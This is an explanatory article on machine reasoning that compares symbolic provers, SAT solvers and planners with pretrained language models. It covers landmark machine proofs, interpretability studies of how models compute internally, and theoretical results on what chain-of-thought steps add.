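# Approaches to machine reasoning: symbolic methods and pretrained models with scaffolding

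## What machine reasoning is and the two ways of building it

In machine reasoning, a computer program works from given information to a conclusion through a series of steps. Examples include proving a theorem from axioms, drawing up a delivery schedule, and working out which rule produced a sequence of numbers. Researchers have built such programs in two main ways. For symbolic systems, people write rules of inference and a procedure for applying them to formal statements. For pretrained models, developers train a large neural network to predict the text in enormous collections of documents, then train it further to work through problems in writing.

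Researchers disagree about how much a process must do to count as reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) defines reasoning as the ability to make inferences, but treats automated reasoning largely as valid deduction of the kind used in mathematics and logic. Many people in the field now use the word more loosely. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), and a little over half of them answered questions on reasoning. About 57% of those thought reasoning must involve multiple steps, while only 37% thought it required a guarantee of correct results and 24% thought it required a formal system and a solver. The panel distinguishes sound formal reasoning, whose conclusions are guaranteed, from reasoning whose conclusions are merely plausible.

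Deduction derives what the premises already imply. If every train on a line stops at Leeds, and the 9:15 runs on that line, then the 9:15 stops at Leeds, and no new fact can make that conclusion false as long as the premises are true. Induction infers a rule from examples, and the rule can be wrong even if every example is accurate. A commuter who has seen the 9:15 arrive late on twenty mornings may conclude that it always does, but it may arrive on time the next morning. Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as the train connections that get a traveller from Leeds to Vienna by Friday. It is difficult mostly because there are so many possible sequences. With ten actions available at every step, there are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps.

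### Finding an answer and checking one

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* uses a party to explain the gap between finding a solution and checking one. A guest who wonders whether they know anyone in the room has to walk round and look at every face. If the host suggests that the guest must know Rose, by the dessert tray, one glance is enough to check. Bonato's *The P vs NP problem* makes the same point with Sudoku. Checking a completed grid means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A puzzle with 30 given digits has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or more than 10⁴⁸. Good solving methods avoid nearly all of these, but solving still takes far more work than checking.

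This gap is why an unreliable source of answers can still be useful. Suppose each guess a program makes has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. After 5,000 guesses, the chance that at least one is right exceeds 99%. A user would have little idea which guess to believe, but a checker, meaning a program that decides whether a proposed answer is correct, can pick out the right one.

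Checkers also have limits. Lean, the most widely used language and proof assistant for formal mathematics, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. It would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, so experts must still look at what the formal proof proves, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

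Soundness and completeness describe how the conclusions a reasoning system can derive relate to those that actually follow from its premises. Logicians write Γ ⊢ α when a system's rules derive the conclusion α from the premises Γ. They write Γ ⊨ α when α follows from Γ, meaning that α holds in every situation where all of Γ holds. A system is sound if Γ ⊢ α implies Γ ⊨ α, meaning that it derives only what follows. It is complete if Γ ⊨ α implies Γ ⊢ α, meaning that it can derive everything that follows. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that asserts nothing is sound and one that asserts everything is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks soundness higher because an incomplete program misses some truths, while an unsound one can produce falsehoods from true information. Completeness also doesn't limit how long a system may take. In first-order logic,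 the standard language for statements about "all" and "some", a complete prover may run forever on a conclusion that does not follow.

### Written rules and trained networks

To use a symbolic theorem prover, a person supplies assumptions and a conclusion in formal notation. The program applies its rules until it finds a proof, establishes that none exists, or runs out of time or memory. EQP, a prover for equations, shows how people and a program can divide the work. In the 1990s it settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to answer. People gave EQP three axioms and knew that it would be enough to show that every such algebra contains some x and y with x + y = x. EQP then completed the proof automatically.

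A pretrained model, by contrast, is a neural network that acquires its abilities through training. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on examples. Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which is not yet very good at answering questions or following instructions. A model's context window is the amount of text it can refer back to as it writes. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or around 2,500 pages by the company's conversion.

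Developers next use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer.

A model answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. They serve as working notes because each new token can draw on the tokens already in the context window. This loop does not check whether each step follows from the one before. Any such check must come from what the network has learned or from scaffolding, the ordinary software outside it that controls how often the model runs, which tools it may use and which outputs to keep. A model that acts through tools, receives the results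 and continues is called an agent.

### A short history

Symbolic methods came first. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw described the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that it found a new and better proof for one of them. Expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as if–then rules, followed in the 1970s and 1980s. They worked in narrow fields, but the rules were expensive to collect and maintain, and commercial interest faded around the end of the 1980s. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) attributes the logic programme's wider problems to incomplete knowledge in almost every application, assertions that are rarely true without exception, and the need to use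 sights, sounds and statistical patterns. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, pulled ahead in the early 2010s, starting with vision and speech. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that language models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the steps written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, in November 2026 and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

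### The usual strengths and weaknesses

Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened a talk in September 2025 with a comparison that many people in the field would recognise. Van den Broeck (2025), in *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, set symbolic AI beside transformers, the network design behind most current language models:

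| | Symbolic AI | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Deductive algorithms, logical and probabilistic | Chains of thought, with reasoning learned from data |
| Correctness | Correct on all problems | Correct on many problems |
| Scope | Limited | Unlimited |
| Computation | Intractable | Tractable |

It is a good starting picture, though every entry needs some qualification.

"Correct on all problems" means correct given the premises. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down in logic, now holds more than 25 million axioms. From the rules that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, its inference engine can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. But not all parents love their children, as the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling objects in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*,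 and a valid deduction from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. Symbolic systems are narrow largely because they work well where people can state the premises exactly, which people can't do for much of ordinary life.

"Intractable" describes the worst case, in which solving time grows so fast with problem size that large instances are impractical to solve. In practice, search strategy matters a great deal. A small textbook proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes 21 steps by brute force and eight with a better strategy. Research problems can need hundreds of thousands of steps. Engineers still rely on symbolic solvers to verify computer hardware and software, which AAAI counts among the important applications of AI.

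For pretrained models, "unlimited scope" means that a model accepts any question that can be put into words, and "tractable" means that it returns something in reasonable time. Neither implies that the answer is right. The table leaves out a practical drawback. Whereas a solver that runs out of time reports no result, a model can give a wrong answer that looks just like a correct one.

The entry "Correct on many problems" goes out of date fastest. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed mathematics and science problems that need novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, but Alpöge announced the Riemann proof within a year.

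### Systems that use both

Many of the strongest systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search procedure to explore them, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many to search in full. The chess program Stockfish also pairs a neural network with a search through legal moves. Other systems have a language model translate a question into Python code, which an ordinary interpreter then runs.

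Van den Broeck presented a less familiar combination, Ctrl-G, which shows in detail how a symbolic component can supply something that a language model lacks. The task is to write a sentence that uses "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, got the order wrong in April 2025. A model that chooses one token at a time has no direct way to compute whether its next choice leaves room for the words still to come. Ctrl-G therefore scores each candidate token by a version of Bayes' rule, where α is the constraint and the prefix is the text so far:

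p(next token | α, prefix) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · p(α | next token, prefix)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the probability that the finished text will satisfy α if it continues with this token. Computing this from the language model is infeasible, because after about twenty tokens there are more possible continuations than atoms in the universe. Ctrl-G instead trains a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, and expresses the constraint as a small machine that moves from state to state as it reads words. Computing the second factor then takes time proportional to n·m·h², where n is the number of tokens still to come, m the number of transitions in the machine and h the number of hidden states in the simpler model (32,768 in Ctrl-G). Any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy gets probability zero, so the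 word order is certain to be right, but the quality of the sentence still depends on the language model.

People disagree about what to conclude from such hybrids. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that exploit computing power through "search and learning". He told *Nature* that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the evidence now favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic components. The AAAI respondents were closer to Marcus. 62% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning are symbolic, although they answered before the results of 2026.

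The two approaches are closer than they sound. Sutton criticizes knowledge that people write in by hand, but he includes search among the methods that work, and the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* credits the Logic Theorist with introducing the idea of "reasoning as search". The labels do not separate the approaches clearly either, since Belle and Marcus themselves leave open whether a model with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same sense as a model with a logic solver.

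Asking which part of a system does what is more informative. In the Robbins proof, people supplied the key reduction and a symbolic program did the search. In the Riemann proof, a mathematician and a pretrained model found the argument, and the symbolic program mainly checked it. Asking which part is improving also matters, because a stronger model, a faster search procedure and more attempts can all raise the same score, but each supports a different forecast.

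## How symbolic systems search for proofs and plans

The rules of a symbolic system are often simple enough to apply by hand. Choosing the next step is harder, because a program may have thousands of legal steps and almost none of them lead to a solution. Theorem provers, SAT solvers and planners choose steps in different ways, and they also differ in what they can express and what they guarantee.

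### Resolution and the given-clause loop

A theorem prover for first-order logic usually adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conjecture follows from the axioms. The prover first rewrites the axioms and the negated conjecture as clauses, which are lists of simple statements, some of them negated, joined by "or". In 1965 John Alan Robinson showed that a single rule, resolution, is enough to refute any contradictory set of clauses. From "C or L" and "D or not L", it derives "C or D". This is sound because C must hold if L is false, and D must hold if L is true.

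The train example from the previous section becomes three clauses, the last of which is the negated conclusion:

1. not OnLine(x) or StopsAtLeeds(x)
2. OnLine(9:15)
3. not StopsAtLeeds(9:15)

Clause 1 applies to every train x. Setting x to 9:15 makes it match clause 2, and resolving the two gives StopsAtLeeds(9:15). Resolving that with clause 3 leaves the empty clause, which cannot be true, so the proof is complete. Finding a substitution that makes two statements match is called unification. Robinson's method computes the most general substitution directly, whereas earlier provers had to try particular values.

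Plain resolution is clumsy with equations. Vampire and E, two of the leading provers, use an extension called superposition, which adds rules for replacing equals by equals. A short Vampire proof, printed by Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, shows how it works. The symbol ◊ stands for some unspecified operation that combines two elements. The assumption, for all x, y, z and w, is

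y ◊ ((z ◊ w) ◊ (y ◊ x)) = x

and the conjecture is

y ◊ (z ◊ (y ◊ x)) = x

The conjecture differs from the assumption only in having z where the assumption has z ◊ w. Vampire negates the conjecture, which gives it three elements a, b and c with b ◊ (c ◊ (b ◊ a)) ≠ a. It then applies the assumption to itself. By the assumption, every element is a product of two elements, so z ◊ w can stand for any element, and the conjecture's equation holds in general. Substituting a, b and c into that equation reduces the negated conjecture to a ≠ a, a contradiction.

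That proof takes two steps, but a harder problem can generate millions of clauses. Provers keep them in order with the given-clause loop. Vampire's version, as Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Vampire Diary*, separates active clauses, which have already taken part in inferences, from passive ones, which are still waiting. The loop runs as follows:

1. Move one clause, the given clause, from the passive set to the active set.
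2. Apply every rule that combines it with the active clauses.
3. Simplify the results, discard those that add nothing and put the rest in the passive set.
4. Stop if the empty clause has appeared, the passive set is empty or time has run out. Otherwise start again.

If the passive set runs out and the prover has thrown away nothing it needed, no contradiction exists and the conjecture does not follow.

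A prover's success depends heavily on which clause it chooses in step 1. Provers tend to prefer short clauses, since the goal is the empty clause, but they also take some old ones so that every clause is eventually processed. No single policy works best on every problem, so Vampire normally runs through a schedule of many strategies and gives each part of the available time. Bolan and colleagues note that Vampire sometimes finds a proof when the user allows it less than 5% of the time it would otherwise need, partly because the shorter limit makes it reach the right strategy sooner. The order in which the axioms are listed can also determine whether a prover finds a proof.

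Superposition is sound and complete. According to *When Agda met Vampire* (2026), Vampire stops only when it reports a theorem or a non-theorem or runs out of resources, although it may also give up in some incomplete configurations. Every complete prover runs forever on some conjectures, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from given axioms. While a prover is still running, its user can't tell whether it will ever finish.

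The guarantee also applies only to the rules as defined on paper, and Vampire is a large program that could contain bugs. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) counts around 200 inference rules in Vampire and presents a way to turn the steps of a Vampire proof into small theorems for Lean to check.

In July 2026, Vampire won every division of CASC, the annual contest for automatic theorem provers, for the second year running, according to *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) by TU Wien Informatics. TU Wien helps develop Vampire. In the 2025 contest, Vampire 5.0 proved 455 of 500 first-order theorems, against 364 for the prover E, according to detailed scores published by the problem library TPTP. An older version, Vampire 4.9, ran for comparison and proved 466. Vampire 5.0 proved only 434 of 1,000 problems from people's work with a proof assistant.

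### Clause learning in SAT solvers

SAT solvers use a much smaller language, in which every variable is either true or false and there is no way to say "for all". Given a set of clauses, the solver must find values that make every clause true or show that none exist. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all is infeasible when n is large.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. It can be worked through by hand on five clauses:

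- a or b
- not a or c
- not b or c
- not c or d
- not c or not d

Suppose the solver guesses that c is true. The fourth clause then forces d to be true and the fifth forces d to be false. These two clauses alone rule out c, so the solver adds a new clause, "not c", and withdraws its guess. With c false, the second clause forces a to be false and the third forces b to be false, which violates the first clause. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so the clauses are unsatisfiable, and it has ruled out all 16 combinations of truth values after a single guess.

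The benefit of learning is easier to see if the solver starts by making a true instead. This forces c to be true, which leads to the same clash over d. A program that only backtracked would conclude that a is false, then find that b must be true, that b forces c, and that c leads to the clash over d again. A clause-learning solver traces the first clash back to c and learns "not c", so it doesn't repeat the mistake through b. In a formula with a million clauses, one learned clause may rule out a great many dead ends.

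SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every SAT problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has such a method, but solvers can handle formulas with millions of clauses and variables. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) notes that formulas from real-world problems tend to be much easier than average, while random ones can be very hard. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

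A SAT solver is sound and complete, and in principle it always finishes. It can also supply evidence for either answer. If the clauses are satisfiable, the evidence is the list of values, which anyone can check in one pass. If they are unsatisfiable, it is the sequence of learned clauses. A checker verifies each learned clause by assuming its opposite, following the forced values and confirming that they conflict. For the five clauses above, the sequence is "not c" followed by the empty clause.

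*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes DRAT, a more flexible certificate format that also accepts clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This lets a solver exploit symmetry. For example, if a problem involves dividing numbers into two interchangeable groups, the solver can put one number in the first group without loss of generality, and the certificate can justify that step.

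The main track of the annual SAT Competition requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, and solvers have 5,000 seconds for each problem. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a problem counted as unsolved if the proof checker ran out of time, and that checking took about as long as solving. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 problems, against 321 for the runner-up. Its developers had used a language model to improve the code of an existing solver, which does not change how certificates work. For 2026 the organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and made them ineligible for the regular prizes.

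The 2026 results also show that extra hardware can help very little. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), written by the group behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports that the winner of the main track, for sequential solvers, solved 276 problems. Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core run had five times as much processor time per problem and solved one more. If each added variable doubles the solving time, five times the computing power is enough for only two more variables.

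Clause learning fails on some problems because no short proof of the kind it produces exists. For example, eleven pigeons obviously cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, and ordinary clause learning produces resolution proofs, so better guessing cannot solve the problem. A program can do far better by exploiting symmetry, since the pigeons are interchangeable. The 2026 main-track winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits such symmetry.

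SMT solvers such as Z3 extend the method to arithmetic and other subjects. Given the constraints x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y < 4, and either x > 5 or y > 5, the SAT part treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and might start by making x > 5 true. A separate arithmetic procedure finds that x > 5, y ≥ 0 and x + y < 4 cannot all hold. The SAT part adds a clause that forbids this combination, then tries y > 5 and fails in the same way, so the constraints have no solution. The arithmetic procedure always reaches an answer if the formulas only add variables and multiply them by constants. If integer variables can multiply one another, no program can decide every case. Vampire passes some arithmetic to Z3. In an example from Bártek and colleagues, "P(x) or 0 > 3x or x ≥ 1" holds for every integer x. Z3 finds that both inequalities fail only at x = 0, so Vampire can conclude P(0).

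### Heuristic search in planners

A planner starts with a set of facts describing the world. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Suppose a road runs from town A through town B to town C. A truck is at A and a parcel is at B. The goal is to have the parcel at C and the truck back at A. The truck can drive between neighbouring towns, load a parcel in the same town, and unload it. Driving from A to B adds "truck at B" and deletes "truck at A".

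The shortest plan has six actions: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload, drive to B, drive to A. A person can find it at once, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of parcels. With ten towns and twenty parcels, the truck can be in any of the ten towns, and each parcel can be in any town or in the truck. That gives 10 × 11²⁰ states, or about 7 × 10²¹. A planner therefore needs a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal.

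One of the most successful heuristics assumes that actions never delete facts. The truck then still counts as being at A after it drives away, so it needs no return journey. This gives an estimate of 4 actions from the starting state, when the true answer is 6, but the estimate is still a useful guide. Once the truck has reached B, it can go back to A, carry on to C without the parcel, or load the parcel. The estimates after these actions are 4, 4 and 3, so the planner loads the parcel. It continues to expand the most promising state and keeps the others in case it gets stuck.

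Fast Forward, a planner from 2000, popularized this heuristic. Fast Downward, from 2004, added an analysis of how the variables in a problem depend on one another. LAMA, which first appeared in 2008, combines Fast Forward's heuristic with landmarks, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as "parcel in truck" in the example. LAMA was still competitive at the 2023 International Planning Competition, where it ranked fourth of 22 in the track for plan quality and outperformed every entrant in the track for speed (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026, *Planner Museum*). It is also a natural baseline for language models, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses it as one.

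Lequen and colleagues ran 29 planners from the competition's history on modern computers, with half an hour for each problem. Levitron, from 2023, solved the most problems, 953, while the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781. But System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in a set called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. Heuristics encode assumptions about what makes a problem easy, and an older planner's assumptions sometimes fit a set of problems better.

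A simple program can check a plan by simulating its actions and confirming that they reach the goal. Some planners guarantee the shortest plan by using an estimate that never exceeds the true distance to the goal, but this usually takes much longer. Fast Forward and LAMA give up that guarantee for speed. Given enough time and memory, a planner that keeps track of every state it visits can also establish that no plan exists, though it may have to explore every reachable state. Some plans are too long to write down in practice. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes only a few lines to describe, but with 64 discs its shortest solution has more than 10¹⁹ moves.

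### Landmark proofs and their cost

Symbolic systems were settling open mathematical questions long before language models could. EQP's 1996 proof about Robbins algebras, which the previous section introduced, concerned this equation, where n plays the part of "not":

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Steve Winker supplied the reduction and had also shown that a weaker condition, n(x + y) = n(x) for some x and y, was sufficient. EQP established the weaker condition on 10 October 1996. McCune (1996), who wrote EQP, reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that the successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. A second prover then reproduced the proof in full detail so that a very simple program could check it.

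The eight days EQP took to find the proof do not include the human effort. Marciszewski (1997) quotes McCune in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* as saying that it was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". The user spent a good deal of time learning how to make EQP search well, by running it many times, studying the output and adjusting the search settings.

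A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution. Heule and colleagues proved that no such split exists, because it already becomes impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, although the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way.

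The SAT translation gives each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second, and gives each triple two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅". There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to divide up 7,825 numbers, so Heule and colleagues used cube-and-conquer. One program split the problem into a million smaller cases, choosing the variables whose values would simplify the formula most. It then split each case again, and a clause-learning solver solved the resulting cases.

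Splitting and solving took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The team estimated that it would have taken about 300,000 hours with the splitting program's default settings. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes and took another 16,000 processor hours to check. To make it possible to share, the team published 68 gigabytes of instructions for regenerating it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check of the million cases by a formally verified program, which took 2,608 processor days and used 389 terabytes of proof files.

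The last step of the argument is easy to follow. Once the solver has fixed which group is which, every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot go in either group. The 200-terabyte proof shows that those four numbers must be divided this way, but it is too long for a person to read, and nobody knows whether a readable proof exists.

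The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, gives the clearest picture of what provers can and can't do. It considered the 4,694 algebraic laws, up to renaming, that use an operation ◊ at most four times, such as the commutative law, x ◊ y = y ◊ x. For each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, participants had to determine whether the first implies the second. Commutativity doesn't imply associativity, for instance, because taking the average of two numbers is commutative but not associative. By April 2025 they had settled every pair and formalised the results in Lean.

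About 37% of the implications are true, and these turned out to be easier to settle than the false ones. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, because the rest follow by chaining implications together. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later ran Vampire separately on every pair without such shortcuts. The first passes settled 99.9% of the pairs with a limit of 500 million processor instructions per attempt, a fraction of a second on a modern machine. After longer runs of up to ten minutes, Vampire had proved all 8,173,585 true implications. The 1,062 pairs it left undecided are all false.

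The result is lopsided because proving an implication and refuting one require different searches. If one law implies another, a finite chain of substitutions leads from one side of the second law to the other, and a complete prover will eventually find it. Refuting an implication requires a counterexample, meaning an operation that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Programs can search for small counterexamples, which are multiplication tables. But 310 of the pairs that Vampire left undecided have only infinite counterexamples, which cannot be written out as finite tables. General methods settled the vast majority of false implications, but perhaps two dozen needed separate, delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

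Provers also helped indirectly with these constructions. A mathematician would guess that a counterexample might have some convenient extra property, then use a prover to try to prove that the implication held whenever the property did. If the prover failed after a long run, the property probably didn't rule out a counterexample, and the mathematician could narrow the search to examples that had it. This is only heuristic evidence, because the proof might have been too hard to find, but it led to an infinite counterexample in at least one difficult case.

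When Bolan and colleagues reported in December 2025, the one question still open was whether one particular law implies another if the operation acts on a finite set. Provers can also settle a question without explaining the answer. Tao found one machine proof so unintelligible that he challenged people to find another proof by any means. A more specialised prover produced a 137-step version, and *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) presents Krympa, a tool that breaks such proofs into parts and reassembles them in a shorter form.

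### Writing the problem down

In all three cases, the problems were easy to state in a formal language. The program that translated the Pythagorean triples problem into clauses had only 19 lines, so a person could check it by eye. But even in mathematics, it is easy to make small mistakes when stating a problem formally. Prover9, an older prover that the Equational Theories Project used heavily, applies an unstated "for all" to an entire formula, even if the user meant it to cover only half. This led participants to false proofs of the one implication that they could not settle.

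It's much harder to state a problem correctly outside mathematics. A planner will send a truck down a closed road if the closure is missing from its input. A delivery company may be able to manage this because the relevant facts are limited and people can add them, but common sense has no such limit. Cyc is the most determined attempt to write common sense down, and it has grown by an average of roughly 600,000 axioms a year.

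The more axioms a system has, the more likely they are to contain a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a prover that works by refutation could "prove" any conjecture from two axioms that contradict each other. The prover Vampire has a special message for this case. Nobody can keep as many statements about everyday life as Cyc contains consistent, so its developers divide them into contexts called microtheories and require consistency only within each one. For example, vampires do not exist in the microtheory for the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in the one for Bram Stoker's novel. Someone then has to decide which contexts apply to a given question.

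More axioms mean more possible steps, which makes the search harder. Cyc relies on many specialised reasoning modules because a general theorem prover would be far too slow on so many axioms. Cyc has found commercial uses in particular fields, but four decades of work have not made it a general common-sense reasoner. Even where it has the right axioms, a person or another program must first translate the question into its formal language.

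## How pretrained models reason by writing out steps

A pretrained model learns to predict the next token, and some tokens are very hard to predict without working something out. The year in a journal citation is one example. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its 36th volume appeared in 1995. A model could predict the year by memorising the date of every volume of every journal, or by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began (36 + 1959 = 1995). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, adds. It uses an internal component that responds to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and the same component is active when a user asks for 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from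 1995 to 1998.

The network learned this rule in training because a general way of adding numbers reduces prediction errors in far more places than a memorised date does. Training on proofs, worked solutions and computer programs has a similar effect, because each line usually depends on the lines above it.

### Inference inside a single prediction

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks then transform the result at each position. Some reasoning can happen in these layers before the model writes anything.

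Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million simpler components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In this copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this explanation, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, which changed its answer to "Sacramento". So the model does work out the state first, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

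The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that a model can reason this way but not how often it does.

Symbolic systems use variables so that one rule can apply to any object, and there is some evidence that language models develop something similar. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, sequences of random words that followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "coin tree coin", which are ABA, "glove salt" should continue with "glove". The model was right 95% of the time, and because the words were random, it could not rely on which words usually go together.

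Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that do the work:

1. In early layers, some heads mark each word by its role, A or B, according to which other word it matches.
2. In middle layers, other heads predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group looks up the word that has that role in the current sequence.

To test this account, the researchers copied internal activity from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt with the same word at the crucial position. The model's preference shifted towards the ABB answer, so the activity must have carried the word's role as well as its identity. Disabling the heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas the same effect required disabling almost all of a comparison set. The activity still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.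 This may help explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

A model can score well without learning variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They then replaced the internal signal for one role with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched. With 200 training examples it almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. In another experiment, they tied some words to a single role during training, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were As and which were Bs. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still scored almost perfectly on ordinary test questions, but swapping the signals had almost no effect. If the vocabulary was also small, the networks failed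 when the researchers reversed the words' roles.

Varied training data mattered much more than network design. Variable-like signals appeared even in plain networks with no attention heads. This counts against the view that neural networks need built-in mechanisms for handling symbols, but it supports the older idea that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind.

### What written steps add

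A pretrained model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Suppose it is given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and asked for the final order. To answer immediately, it has to combine all the instructions in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the order after each instruction, it only has to apply one instruction at a time. Each written token goes back into the input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last one. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the written solution.

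In complexity theory, TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, however long the input is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers that answer without written steps place them inside TC⁰. Theorists widely believe that the five-cups problem is outside it.

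Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from different numbers of steps:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the five-cups problem |
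| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

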